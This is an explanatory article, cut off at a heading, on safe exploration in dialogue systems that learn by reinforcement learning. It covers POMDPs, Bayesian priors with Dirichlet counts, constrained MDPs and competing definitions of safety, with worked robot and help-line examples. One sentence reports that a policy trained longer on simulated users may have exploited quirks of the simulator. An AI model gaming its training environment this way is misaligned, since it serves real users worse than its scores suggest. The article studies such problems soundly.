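# Safe exploration when a dialogue system learns from its users: what priors and posterior updating can do

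## How a dialogue system learns by trial and error

A dialogue system is a computer program that converses with people in speech or text, usually to help them with a task such as finding a restaurant or changing a flight. At every turn it has to choose an action, such as answering, asking the person to repeat, or carrying out a command. Designers can write rules for these choices, or they can let the system find out over many conversations which actions work. The standard method for this is reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical score for the results, and shifts towards the actions that score well.

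The only sure way to find out what an untried reply does is to give it to a user, and a bad reply can waste that person's time, misinform them or send them to the wrong place. Researchers who study safe exploration look for ways to limit this harm while the system keeps learning. One proposal is to give the system prior knowledge about its users and its own errors, expressed as probabilities that it updates after each conversation. The most direct tests of this proposal date from 2011 to 2013 and used spoken-dialogue systems. Deployed systems now run on large language models, but a system that learns from its users still has to try untested replies on them.

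### States, actions and rewards

Reinforcement learning treats a conversation as a series of steps. At each step the conversation has a state, which covers what the user wants and what both sides have said so far. The system takes an action, the state changes with some probability, and the system receives a reward, a number its designers chose to express how good the outcome is. This model is called a Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The thesis chapter *Probabilistic models of dialogue* explains that the system can still have a memory, because designers can put as much of the conversation's history into the state as they like, though the assumption is often misread as ruling this out.

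Designers commonly give a large positive reward for a completed task, a large negative one for a failure and a small penalty for making the user repeat something. Gašić and Young (2014), in *Gaussian processes for POMDP-based dialogue manager optimisation*, used a simpler scheme for a telephone system that recommended restaurants in Cambridge. A successful dialogue earned 20 points, an unsuccessful one earned nothing, and each turn lost one point, up to a limit of 30 turns. A success in six turns scored 14 and a failure in six turns scored −6. A caller who gives up without an answer counts the same as one sent to the wrong restaurant after the same number of turns. Because a system learns to avoid only what lowers its reward, it would not learn from this scheme to treat either failure as worse than the other.

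The rule by which the system chooses its next action in each situation is its policy. To compare policies, one needs to look past the next reward, since a clarifying question costs a point now and may save a failed dialogue later. The Q-function does this. For each state s and action a, it gives the total reward to expect from taking a now and following the policy afterwards:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

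R(s, a) is the immediate reward. The sum is over every possible next state s′, with each state's value V(s′) weighted by its probability. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count relative to immediate ones. Given the Q-function for the best policy, the best action in any state is the one with the highest Q.

### Exploring and exploiting

A new system has to estimate its Q-function from experience. Taking the action with the highest estimate is called exploitation. If the system only exploits, and its first two attempts at confirming a caller's request happen to go badly, its estimate for confirming drops, it stops confirming, and it never collects the data that would correct the estimate. So it must sometimes explore, which means taking an action that does not look best, or whose value is uncertain, to gain information.

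Epsilon-greedy exploration is the simplest rule for mixing exploration and exploitation. With probability 1 − ε the system takes the action with the highest estimated Q, and with probability ε it picks an action at random. Designers set ε by hand, and even a modest value affects many users. At ε = 0.1, a dialogue with six system turns has a 47% chance of containing at least one randomly chosen action.

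In their 2011 conference paper *On-line policy optimisation of spoken dialogue systems via live interaction*, Gašić, Jurčíček and colleagues considered random exploration a poor fit for real users, especially customers. A random choice can be any action, including one already known to be bad. The user then has to deal with a mistake from which the system learns almost nothing. Designers can reduce this problem by listing the permissible actions for every state, but then they write by hand much of what the system was supposed to learn.

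### The user's wish is hidden

In practice a dialogue system can rarely observe its state directly. It has to infer what the person said and wanted from the error-prone output of a speech recogniser. Researchers therefore moved from the Markov decision process to the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which models step-by-step decisions when the true state is hidden. A POMDP adds a set of possible observations and the probability of each observation in each state.

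The system now keeps a belief state, meaning a probability for every state that the present dialogue might be in. After each action a and observation o it updates the old belief b to a new belief b′:

b′(s′) = η P(o | s′) Σ P(s′ | s, a) b(s)

The sum gives the probability of each new state before the system accounts for the new observation. The term P(o | s′) then gives more weight to states that make the observation likely and less to the rest, and η rescales the results so that they add up to one. The system applies Bayes' rule in this way at every turn. The policy maps beliefs to actions, and Q becomes a function of the belief and the action.

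### A robot with two destinations

*Building Adaptive Dialogue Systems Via Bayes-Adaptive POMDPs* (Png, Pineau and Chaib-draa, 2012) adopts a small existing test problem in which a person tells an assistive robot to go to the bedroom or the bathroom. The robot mishears 15% of requests. It earns 10 points for going to the right room, loses 100 for going to the wrong one, and loses 1 each time it asks again. If the robot is given all of these numbers, as we assume for now, it can calculate when to ask again and when to go to a room.

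The robot starts by giving each room a probability of 0.5. It then hears "bedroom". The probability of hearing this is 0.85 if the person wants the bedroom and 0.15 if not, so the robot's belief in the bedroom rises to 0.85. Driving there at once has an expected reward of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5, so the robot should not move yet, even though the person probably wants the bedroom.

If a second request agrees with the first, the belief rises to 0.85² / (0.85² + 0.15²), or 0.970, and the value of driving rises to +6.7. A third matching request raises the belief to 0.995 and the value of driving to +9.4. The table compares driving immediately with asking once more, assuming the robot can keep asking after that if necessary.

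| Requests heard, all agreeing | Belief in that room | Value of driving now | Value of asking again |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | −45.0 | 5.2 |
| 1 | 0.850 | −6.5 | 6.2 |
| 2 | 0.970 | 6.7 | 7.8 |
| 3 | 0.995 | 9.4 | 8.6 |

After two requests, driving has an expected value of 6.7, but asking a third time has a higher one, 7.8. With probability 0.83 the third request agrees with the first two, and driving is then worth 9.4. With probability 0.17 it disagrees, and the belief falls back to 0.85. The robot can then ask again, and its position is worth 6.2. If it had to drive at that point, it would expect −6.5, and the third request would be worth only 5.7 overall. A planner therefore has to allow for three further requests to find that asking is better. If it allows for only one or two, the robot drives after the second request.

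A robot that drives as soon as one answer leads the other by two goes to the wrong place in 3.0% of dialogues. Waiting for a lead of three cuts that to about 0.5% but raises the average number of requests from 2.7 to 4.2. The robot's caution comes entirely from the size of the penalty, the known error rate and how far ahead it plans, without a separate instruction to be careful.

Asking again tells the robot what this person wants in this dialogue, but it isn't the kind of exploration that changes a policy. The next dialogue starts again at 0.5, and the robot has nothing lasting to learn because every number is already known.

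### Learning the unknown numbers

A robot in a new home mishears 15% of requests but does not know this error rate, which is a fixed parameter it has to learn. One way to estimate the rate is to use only the observed frequency. *Probabilistic models of dialogue* shows the weakness of this method with a weather example, in which the estimated probability of cold weather is 100% after a single cold day. A robot that estimated its error rate this way would conclude, after one correctly heard request, that it never mishears. It would then act on each request after hearing it once, and drive to the wrong room 15% of the time.

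Bayesian learning starts instead from a prior, a probability distribution over the unknown parameter that the designers supply before any user data arrive. Bayes' rule turns the prior into a posterior, the same distribution after the data D have come in:

P(θ | D) = P(D | θ) P(θ) / P(D)

When the unknown parameter θ is an error rate, updating the estimate can come down to counting. Suppose the designers expect the robot to mishear one request in five, and they give this guess the weight of ten past observations, eight heard correctly and two misheard. These imagined observations are called pseudo-counts. The robot then takes ten real requests, and its users confirm that it heard nine correctly and misheard one. Adding the counts gives 17 heard correctly and 3 misheard, so the expected error rate falls from 20% to 15%. The real requests alone would have given 10%. More pseudo-counts in the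 same ratio would have kept the estimate closer to 20%.

Not every learner keeps such numbers. Model-free methods skip the error rates and transition probabilities and adjust the Q-values directly. The SARSA algorithm, which researchers have used widely for dialogue, makes this correction after each step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The term in brackets is the difference between what the step turned out to be worth (the reward r plus the estimated value of the next step) and the old estimate. The learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves. A model-based method first estimates the model's probabilities and then plans with them, as the robot did.

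Lison (2013), in *Model-based Bayesian Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Management*, argued for the second approach because it lets designers write what they know about a domain directly into the model. This matters for safety because designers can fairly easily state in advance roughly how often a recogniser fails, but would find it much harder to state the long-run value of every action in every belief state. Bayesian methods do not require an explicit model, though. Gašić and Young, for example, placed a prior on the Q-function itself.

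Planning with a model takes time, because the number of beliefs the planner may have to consider typically grows exponentially with the number of steps it looks ahead. Lison's planner looked two steps ahead. In a test based on recorded dialogues, Png and colleagues found that searching more than three steps ahead was too slow, and that searching more than two brought no obvious gain. Both planned with parameters that were still uncertain, which makes the search even larger.

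### Practising on simulated users

Any of these methods can learn online or offline. An online learner revises its policy from conversations with live users, the people who talk to the deployed system while it is still learning. An offline learner learns before release, from recorded dialogues or from a simulated user, a program that plays the part of the person. *Uncertainty management for on-line optimisation of a POMDP-based large-scale spoken dialogue system* (Daubigney, Gašić and colleagues, 2011) reported that developers at the time usually optimised the policy on simulated dialogues and then released it.

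They did so because the ordinary methods needed so much data. Gašić and Young put the requirement at about 100,000 dialogues for one well-known POMDP system and at between 100,000 and a million for another. These systems need so many because the belief state is continuous and has many dimensions. Gašić and Young's own restaurant system tracked 25 concepts, each with between 3 and 150 possible values. The live trial that Gašić and colleagues ran in 2011 with paid recruits collected 2,960 dialogues in 24 days, and at that pace 100,000 dialogues would take more than two years. The early dialogues would also go badly. When the same group let people talk to a system that chose its actions at random, it completed 17.7% of the assigned tasks in full.

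A system can make all of those failures with a simulated user instead of a real one. Gašić and Young used a simulated user that had a goal, such as finding a restaurant of a certain kind, and an agenda of what it still had to say to reach that goal. A second program corrupted its utterances to imitate a speech recogniser, so that 15% of the time the true meaning was missing from the ten candidates that the system received. Developers could write such a simulator by hand or derive it from recorded dialogues. Some tuned it on Wizard-of-Oz sessions, in which a hidden person operates the system.

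In this way, the policy learns how to deal with the simulator. Gašić and Young trained policies on simulated dialogues and then tested them on people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Their Gaussian-process method reached a success rate with people of 93.5% after 10,000 simulated dialogues and 91.2% after 100,000. They suggested that the longer-trained policy might have exploited quirks of the simulated user that human callers do not share, but the gap is small enough to be chance. A policy that they trained on 1,000 dialogues with human callers reached 96.8%, which is a firmer result. Those callers were also paid recruits with assigned tasks, so the training conditions matched the test conditions more closely than they would match ordinary use.

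Simulators have changed a great deal since then, but the mismatch with real users remains. Developers now prompt a language model to play the user. *MirrorBench* (2026), a benchmark of how human-like these simulators are, reports that they match the variability of real conversation better than the old rule-based programs, but that their replies also ramble and stray from the assigned role and goal. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) reports that developers who train assistants through simulation still rely on role-playing language models, even though a growing body of work finds that these models' utterances are more predictable and cooperative than people's.

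Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) made the largest of these comparisons in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. They took τ-bench, a test in which an AI agent handles customer-service requests for an airline and a shop, and replaced its simulated customer with 451 people over 165 tasks. They then scored 31 language-model simulators from 0 to 100 on how closely they matched those people in how they behaved, how often the agent succeeded with them and how they rated the agent. The best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another in the same way.

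The simulators tended to supply all their details at the start, showed little real uncertainty, and adjusted without comment when the agent made an error, where a person would have objected. As a result, the agent succeeded more often with them than with people. Better general-purpose models were not reliably better simulators. Four models that their developers had tuned specifically to imitate people scored between 46.9 and 67.2.

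Zhou and colleagues tested simulators for evaluating agents, so their figures do not measure how much worse a policy becomes when it trains on a simulator. The simulators' bias is still bad for safety, because a simulated user that never gets annoyed and seldom objects gives a learner little evidence about the replies that people mind most.

The error from simulated users also varies with the task and the speaker. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) ran the shop tasks with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The agent's success rate shifted by up to 9 percentage points depending on which language model played the customer. Simulated users made the agent look worse than it was on hard tasks and better than it was on moderately difficult ones. They were the poorest substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian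 English, so a system trained only in simulation probably has the most left to learn from those speakers once it is in use.

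## What counts as harm from exploration, and what counts as safe

Some bad replies to live users have nothing to do with learning. The robot that waits for a lead of three still drives to the wrong room in about 0.5% of dialogues, although it knows its error rate exactly. García and Fernández (2015) point out in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* that even an optimal policy can do badly in some cases, because outcomes depend partly on chance. The robot that wrongly treats its hearing as perfect goes to the wrong room 15% of the time, and the extra 14.5 percentage points are the harm from not having learned yet.

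That robot takes the action that looks best according to a wrong estimate, so strictly speaking it isn't exploring. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) defines safe exploration as minimising the harm that arises from an algorithm's learning process, which is broad enough to cover this case. The broad definition suits users, because a person in the wrong room has the same problem whether the robot was experimenting or mistaken.

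Daubigney and colleagues separated the two kinds of error by scoring each learner twice, using simulated users. They tested the learned policy with exploration switched off, and they recorded the rewards earned during training. Three exploration rules produced similarly good final policies, but during training one levelled off at about 10 points per dialogue and the other two at about 12. Under the scoring that Gašić and Young also used, that gap equals two extra turns in every dialogue, or one extra failure in every ten dialogues.

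The size of the harm also depends on what the learner is compared with. A learner can fall short of the best possible policy and still serve people better than the system it replaced. *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta, 2020) describes a line of work called conservative exploration, which requires the learner to do about as well as an existing baseline policy, or better. If the baseline is poor, the learner can explore a good deal without leaving users worse off on average.

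### How the meaning of "safe" changed

Early dialogue papers used "safe" in a modest sense. Daubigney and colleagues wrote that learning should be safe, meaning that the system should not repeatedly choose bad actions. They had in mind an earlier rule that sometimes tried whichever action had the most uncertain value. That rule could keep choosing an action with a very low estimated value as long as its value stayed slightly more uncertain than the others. Their own rules also considered the estimated value. They acknowledged that the system would still choose bad actions, only less often, and they set no limit on how many were acceptable.

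Safe exploration is harder in robotics, because a crash can end the experiment. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) observed that the guarantees for most exploration algorithms assumed ergodicity, meaning that the learner can get from any state to any other. That assumption fails for a helicopter that cannot fly again after a crash, so they defined exploration as safe if the learner can still return to where it started.

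By 2015 the term was broad. García and Fernández define it as requiring reasonable performance, respect for safety constraints, or both, during learning, deployment, or both. A system that harms many people while it learns but behaves well afterwards could therefore qualify. They also point out that a learner that starts with no outside knowledge, such as a prior, has to visit a bad state before it can label the state as bad, so it cannot avoid all harm in high-risk settings.

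In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei and colleagues (2016) called safe exploration arguably the most studied of the research problems they listed. They warned that following a consistent exploration plan over many steps could do more harm than acting at random. They thought prior knowledge could help. For example, someone who wants to learn about tigers can buy a tiger or a book, and needs to know very little about tigers to see which is safer. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019) listed many competing definitions of safety and proposed constraints as the standard one.

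### Four definitions

*Low regret.* Let J_r(π) be the expected reward of a dialogue under policy π, let π\* be the best policy, and let π_n be the policy that the learner uses in dialogue n. Over N dialogues,

Regret(N) = Σ [J_r(π\*) − J_r(π_n)]

A learner is safe in this sense if its regret stays small. Theorists often ask for regret that grows more slowly than the number of dialogues, N, so that the average loss per dialogue shrinks towards zero. Harm affects regret only through the reward, so slightly faster service for many users can outweigh serious harm to one.

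To keep harm apart from reward, researchers use a constrained Markov decision process, a model that Eitan Altman set out in 1999. It adds a cost function c(s, a), which measures the harm of taking action a in state s, and a limit d. The learner then has to

maximise J_r(π) = E[Σ γᵗ r(s_t, a_t)]

subject to J_c(π) = E[Σ γᵗ c(s_t, a_t)] ≤ d

Here t numbers the turns from zero, and E is the average over the dialogues the policy could produce. If c is 1 for a bad reply and 0 otherwise, and γ is 1, then J_c is the expected number of bad replies per dialogue, and d = 0.1 allows an average of one bad reply per ten dialogues. Oddly, a smaller γ makes later bad replies count less. At γ = 0.9, a bad reply in the tenth turn counts only 39% as much as one in the first.

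A limit on expected cost still allows some harm. Suppose a cautious reply earns 5 points and never harms anyone, while a bold one earns 8 and harms one user in five. With d = 0.1, the best policy gives the bold reply to a random half of the users and earns 6.5 on average. Two users in the same position can get different replies, and the system harms one user in ten, which is as many as the limit allows. Efroni and colleagues note that the best policy under a constraint may have to be random. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) describes a stricter alternative, which keeps the cost under the limit at every step. According to the survey, such constraints are hard for learners to satisfy, and designers often enforce them from outside the learner.

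The *safe final policy* requirement applies the constraint J_c(π_N) ≤ d only to π_N, the policy that the learner ends up with. It doesn't limit the harm that earlier policies do.

*Safety throughout learning* requires every policy that users interact with to satisfy J_c(π_n) ≤ d, for all n from 1 to N. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) combines this condition with regret. Its learner may receive less reward than the best policy while it learns, but it has to respect the cost limit in every episode. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) extends the condition to auxiliary policies, which are slightly altered versions of the main policy that a training algorithm runs only to find out which way to adjust it. This makes sense for live users, who may receive replies from those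 versions too.

Under this definition, the limit applies from the first policy, π_1, so learning cannot begin unless designers know a safe policy before the first user arrives. Chen and colleagues assume that designers have one, such as a fine-tuned language model that meets every limit with some margin. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (2021) analyses a learner that repeats its known safe policy for several episodes, until its estimates are good enough to show that similar policies are also safe.

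*Recoverability.* The learner never enters a state from which there is no recovery. Moldovan and Abbeel give this a probabilistic form. The learner holds a belief β over the possible worlds, leaves a home state s₀ and explores until someone recalls it at time T, when it is in state S_T. Its exploration policy is δ-safe if there is a single return policy π_r for which

E[P(π_r leads from S_T back to s₀)] ≥ δ

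The average is over the belief β and the states the learner might be in when it is recalled. Setting δ to 1 would rule out almost everything, since most environments carry a tiny chance of disaster.

They also show that simpler versions of the definition fail, and two of their counterexamples carry over to a dialogue system with a prior. In the first, a reply offends users. In half of the possible worlds only an apology keeps them, in the other half only a transfer to a human does, and the wrong choice makes them leave. Every world has a way to recover, but the system cannot tell which one will work. In the second, offended users either always answer the next message or never answer again, with a prior probability of 0.5 each. A planner that uses only the average model assumes a 50% chance of an answer at each attempt, so it calculates a 99.9% chance that at least one of ten attempts will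 succeed. The real chance is 50%. A system therefore has to check recoverability against its whole belief, not just against the average model.

Ray and colleagues object that a rule against irreversible actions forbids good ones too. A customer who asks for a non-refundable ticket wants the system to do something it can't undo. Dialogue adds another difficulty, because a system that starts afresh with each caller always returns to its starting state. Every mistake therefore looks recoverable unless the model's state includes what happened to the user.

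### Two learners compared

Suppose two learners each hold 1,000 dialogues. Learner A gives 40 bad replies in the first 100 dialogues and none after that. Learner B gives 5 in every 100 throughout. The designers set a limit of 10 bad replies per 100 dialogues. Every bad reply reduces the reward by the same amount, and the best policy would give none.

| Meaning of "safe" | Learner A | Learner B |
|---|---|---|
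| Low regret | 40 bad replies in all | 50 bad replies in all |
| Safe final policy | Within the limit (0 per 100) | Within the limit (5 per 100) |
| Safety throughout learning | Breaks the limit (40 in the first 100) | Within the limit |
| Recoverability | Depends on what the bad replies led to | Depends on what the bad replies led to |

A has the lower regret, but only A breaks the limit during learning. The ranking by regret also depends on how long the system runs. After 500 dialogues, B has given 25 bad replies and A has given 40. Both totals are 40 after 800 dialogues, and after 10,000 A still has 40 while B has 500.

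Even measures of harm alone can miss A's bad start. Ray and colleagues recommend judging exploration by the cost rate, the average cost over the whole of training. By that measure A (0.04 per dialogue) does better than B (0.05). Efroni and colleagues distinguish two ways of adding up violations. The first adds the signed differences from the limit, so good periods cancel bad ones. A is 30 over the limit in the first hundred dialogues and 10 under it in each of the other nine hundreds, which gives a total of −60, well within the limit. The second adds only the excesses, which gives 30 for A and 0 for B. Efroni and colleagues could prove only the weaker, signed kind of bound for the methods that many practical algorithms rely on.

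Letting good dialogues cancel out bad ones makes little sense when each dialogue involves a different person. *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (2023) argues for a separate guarantee in every episode because a robot should not suffer damage while it learns to walk. The argument is stronger for a dialogue system, where good service to the 900th caller does not make up for bad service to the 50th.

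Raw counts can also mislead, because the constraint applies to a policy's expected cost. If B's true rate is 5% per dialogue, there is about an 11% chance that at least one of its ten blocks will have more than 10 bad replies. A's 40 in 100 is far too many to explain by chance at that rate.

Which learner to prefer depends on the harm. If a bad reply means a poor restaurant tip, A is the better choice for any service that will run for long. If a bad reply can injure someone, the gains to later users don't justify the risk A poses to its first 100 users, and B's steady 5% would be unacceptable too. A sensible specification would limit both the rate of bad replies at each stage and their total number.

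### Harms that one limit can miss

Average performance can improve while a small group of users keeps getting bad service. Suppose 4% of callers speak a dialect that the recogniser handles poorly, and all of them get bad replies while nobody else does. The overall rate is 4 bad replies per 100 dialogues, so the system stays within a limit of 10 throughout learning. If service to everyone else gets faster, average reward can rise too. Designers can set a separate limit on bad replies to this group. To keep the group's rate at or below 10 per 100, they would need a limit of 0.4 per 100 dialogues overall. They also need to know that the group exists, and it takes about 2,500 dialogues to get 100 from its members.

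Harms also differ in severity. Sending someone to the wrong restaurant wastes an evening, while wrong advice in a medical emergency, one of the examples that Ray and colleagues give, can kill. Counting bad replies gives both errors the same weight. Designers could weight the restaurant error 1 and the medical error 1,000, but a single limit d on the expected total per dialogue then lets the learner make more medical errors if it makes fewer restaurant errors. With d = 0.1, a system that stops making restaurant errors could give wrong medical advice once in 10,000 dialogues and stay within the limit. Separate limits for each kind of error prevent this, but someone still has to choose them, and García and Fernández count the choice of threshold among the main drawbacks of the constrained approach. An expected total also doesn't show how bad the worst outcomes are, so some researchers use risk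 measures instead.

Adding a large penalty for the medical error to the reward would not avoid the choice. Ray and colleagues point out that designers cannot tell before training which penalty will produce the level of safety they want. If the penalty is too small, the learner behaves unsafely, and if it is too large, the learner may learn nothing.

Regret can understate the harm when a user hangs up. Under Gašić and Young's scoring, a caller who leaves after two turns scores −2, while one who persists for twelve turns and then fails scores −12, so the early hang-up adds less regret. Carrara, Laroche and colleagues (2018) warned in *Safe transfer learning for dialogue applications* that a system may lose such a user for good, leaving the learner with fewer successful dialogues to learn from. They simulated a form-filling system that could ask callers to key in an answer, which removed recognition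 errors but made some callers hang up. One learner mixed in a cautious hand-written policy that avoided the keypad, and another mixed in a policy that used it. The final learned policies earned the same score, so testing them could not have shown which learner had driven more callers away.

Users who leave can also distort the later figures. If the 40 people who got bad replies from learner A never call again, A's clean record over the next 900 dialogues may be partly due to the absence of its most difficult callers. Recoverability is the definition that best fits this case, provided the state tracks each person across dialogues.

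Some harm appears only after the dialogue has ended. For example, a caller gets the wrong opening hours, says thank you and finds the door locked the next day. The dialogue is logged as a success, and the error doesn't count as harm under any of the four definitions unless the cost function includes it. Designers can have experts check the replies or add later complaints to the cost function, but complaints take time to arrive. If a harm takes 30 days to come to light, a system running at the pace of the 2011 live trial holds another 3,700 dialogues before it has any evidence of that harm to update on. Until then, only prior knowledge about which replies are dangerous can protect callers from it.

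## Beliefs about unknown parameters, and the priors they start from

Prior knowledge can protect users only if designers write it in a form the system can plan with and later data can correct. In a POMDP, this means giving the system a second belief. The robot with two destinations already has a belief about which room the current user wants. If its error rate is unknown, it also needs a belief about how often it mishears.

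The belief about the room starts afresh with every request, but what the robot has learned about its hearing remains useful because the same microphone and recogniser will handle the next request. In their simulations, Png and colleagues likewise reset the user's intention at the end of each dialogue but carried the posterior over the unknown parameters into the next one.

Designers also have to decide whether all users share one parameter or each user has their own. Error rates depend on the speaker's accent and on background noise as well as on the recogniser. A wheelchair with one owner can keep a single estimate, but a telephone service has many callers. Suppose it recognises the speech of half of them correctly 95% of the time and the other half 55% of the time. A single shared estimate will settle at 75% and become more certain as data accumulates, but it will remain wrong for every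 caller because the model uses one rate for all of them.

### Counts as a probability distribution

Two pseudo-counts were enough to describe a robot that hears each request either correctly or wrongly. Most parameters have more outcomes than that. The robot might hear the right room, the wrong room or nothing at all, with three unknown probabilities that add up to one. The usual prior for such a case is the Dirichlet distribution, which has one count for each outcome. With counts ψ₁ to ψ_k, the density of a set of probabilities p₁ to p_k is

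f(p₁, …, p_k) ∝ p₁^(ψ₁ − 1) × … × p_k^(ψ_k − 1)

and the expected probability of outcome i is

E[p_i] = ψ_i / (ψ₁ + … + ψ_k)

With counts of 7, 1 and 2, the robot expects to hear the right room 70% of the time, the wrong room 10% and nothing 20%. If it hears nothing after the next request, it adds one to the last count, and the expected probabilities become 64%, 9% and 27%. No other calculation is necessary, because updating a Dirichlet distribution on an observed outcome always gives another Dirichlet distribution. *A Bayesian Approach for Learning and Planning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Ross, Pineau and colleagues, 2011) notes that most researchers choose this prior for its convenience.

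The counts can be fractional. Lison ran recorded speech through a real recogniser and fitted a Dirichlet distribution to the results, with counts of 5.4, 0.52 and 1.6. On average, this distribution gives 72% of the probability to the correct utterance, 7% to an incorrect one and 21% to no recognition.

The total of the counts reflects how sure the designers are. Counts of 8 and 2 give the same expected accuracy as counts of 80 and 20, but the standard deviation is 12 percentage points for the smaller pair and 4 for the larger. If the robot then mishears 10 of its first 20 real requests, the estimate falls to 60% with the smaller prior and to 75% with the larger one. Doshi and Roy (2007), in *Efficient Model Learning for Dialog Management*, asked the designer for both a best guess and the size of the imaginary sample behind it.

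### Adding the counts to the hidden state

Adding one to the right count requires knowing whether the robot heard correctly, which depends on what the person wanted. Doshi and Roy therefore waited until a dialogue had ended successfully, then used the Viterbi algorithm, a standard method in speech recognition, to reconstruct the most likely sequence of user intentions. They updated the counts as if that reconstruction were true. The reconstruction usually went wrong when a simulated user changed their mind during the dialogue. The algorithm attributed the whole conversation to the later wish, so words that the system had heard correctly at the start counted as errors. As a result, the system's estimate of its hearing accuracy was too low, and its policy became slightly too cautious.

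The Bayes-adaptive POMDP, which Ross, Chaib-draa and Pineau (2007) introduced in *Bayes-Adaptive POMDPs*, does not commit itself to one reconstruction. It treats the counts as part of the hidden state. Each possible state s of the dialogue is paired with a possible set of counts ψ, and researchers call such a pair a hyperstate. The system's belief b then gives a probability to every hyperstate. After action a and observation o, it updates that belief as follows:

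b′(s′, ψ′) = η Σ P(s′ | s, a) b(s, ψ) × ψ(s′, a, o) / Σ ψ(s′, a, z)

Here ψ(s′, a, o) is the number of times, in this possible history, that observation o followed action a in state s′. The new counts ψ′ are the old ones with one added to that entry. The first sum runs over the old states s and the second over every possible observation z. The formula is the ordinary POMDP update, except that a ratio of counts replaces the known probability P(o | s′). Transition probabilities can also have counts, but Png and colleagues treated only the observation probabilities as unknown because they considered these the most relevant for practical dialogue systems.

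The table applies the update to the robot, starting from 8 pseudo-counts for hearing correctly and 2 for mishearing. Each cell gives the probability of a hyperstate, followed by its two counts.

| Requests heard so far | User wants the bedroom | User wants the bathroom |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.500 (8, 2) | 0.500 (8, 2) |
| "Bedroom" | 0.800 (9, 2) | 0.200 (8, 3) |
| "Bedroom", "bedroom" | 0.923 (10, 2) | 0.077 (8, 4) |
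| "Bedroom", "bathroom" | 0.500 (9, 3) | 0.500 (9, 3) |

After two matching requests, the robot assigns a probability of 0.923 to the bedroom. A robot that took its accuracy to be exactly 80% would assign 0.941. The uncertain robot is less confident because, if the person wants the bathroom, it has already misheard once, which suggests poor hearing and makes a second mistake more likely. Driving to the bedroom therefore has an expected value of 1.5 points for the uncertain robot and 3.5 for the other. Replacing the distribution over accuracy with its average would remove this extra caution.

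The robot can learn something about its hearing without anyone telling it which requests it got right. When two requests disagree, it must have misheard one of them, whichever room the person wants. Its expected accuracy falls from 80% to 75%, although it has learned nothing about the room. Two matching requests raise its expected accuracy to 82%.

This only works if the prior favours correct hearing. If the robot starts with one pseudo-count for each outcome, every accuracy from 0 to 100% is equally likely. Hearing "bedroom" ten times is then just as likely if the person wants the bathroom and the recogniser is bad as if the person wants the bedroom and the recogniser is good, so its belief that the person wants the bedroom stays at 0.5 however often it asks. To learn anything, the robot would need an outright confirmation or have to drive to one of the rooms at an expected loss of 45 points.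 Ross and colleagues call an uninformative prior a safe choice when no data are available, but they warn that several parameter values may fit the data equally well. In this task, the uninformative prior would be a poor choice for the first user.

### The learning loop

Png and colleagues combined these updates with planning. Their procedure comes down to the following steps.

1. Before release, choose the counts that express the prior.
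2. When a dialogue starts, reset the belief about the user's goal and keep the belief about the counts.
3. Imagine the possible actions and observations over the next few steps, updating both the goal and the counts along every branch.
4. Take the action with the highest expected total reward and observe what the user says.
5. Update the probability of every hyperstate by the formula above.
6. Discard all but the K most probable hyperstates and rescale their probabilities to add up to one.
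7. Return to step 3, or to step 2 if the dialogue has ended.

The counts change within the imagined future in step 3 as well as after real conversations. This lets the planner work out in advance what it would do differently once it had learned something. Ross and colleagues write the value function for the simpler case in which the state is visible and φ counts the transitions between states:

V(s, φ) = max over a of { R(s, a) + γ Σ [φ(s, a, s′) / Σ φ(s, a, s″)] V(s′, φ′) }

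The term V(s′, φ′) uses the counts as they will be after the step. If an action is likely to produce data that improve later choices, its value rises, so the planner needs no separate rule for exploration.

For example, suppose a help line has a standard reply known to solve 60% of callers' problems. Its designers add a new reply and give it one pseudo-count for success and one for failure, so the new reply's expected success rate starts at 50%. The table shows the expected number of callers helped if the system always gives the standard reply, and if it gives the new reply to the first caller and plans optimally from then on.

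| Callers to come | Standard reply only | New reply to the first caller |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1.20 | 1.13 |
| 3 | 1.80 | 1.78 |
| 4 | 2.40 | 2.43 |

With four callers to come, trying the new reply is worthwhile because the system can keep using it if it works and return to the standard reply if it fails. To get this information, the system gives the first caller a 50% chance of help instead of 60%. The planner still chooses the new reply because it adds up the rewards of all four callers, and the formula doesn't limit how much any one of them can lose.

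A planner that uses only average parameter values never makes this trade. In the example, it would compare 50% with 60% and always give the standard reply. Doshi and Roy planned this way, having shown that it gives the best policy for a system that does not expect to learn. As a result, they could not guarantee that their system would reach the best policy.

Looking only a short way ahead has much the same effect. If the help line's planner considered only the next three callers, it would not try the new reply either. Png and colleagues searched at most three actions ahead in dialogues of up to 20 actions, so their planner would seldom search as far as the next dialogue and would leave out most of the benefit to later users. In his master's thesis on the same systems, *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning for POMDP-based Dialogue Systems*, Png (2011) encouraged exploration by drawing parameter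 values at random from the Dirichlet distribution instead of using their averages. He also warned that a poor prior might keep the system from ever trying an action.

*Better Optimism By Bayes* (2014) points out that even with unlimited computing power, planning over counts produces a policy that can do no better, on average, than the best policy for a planner that knows the true parameters. The two policies do equally well if, for example, the prior gives all its probability to the true parameters.

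### Making the calculation manageable

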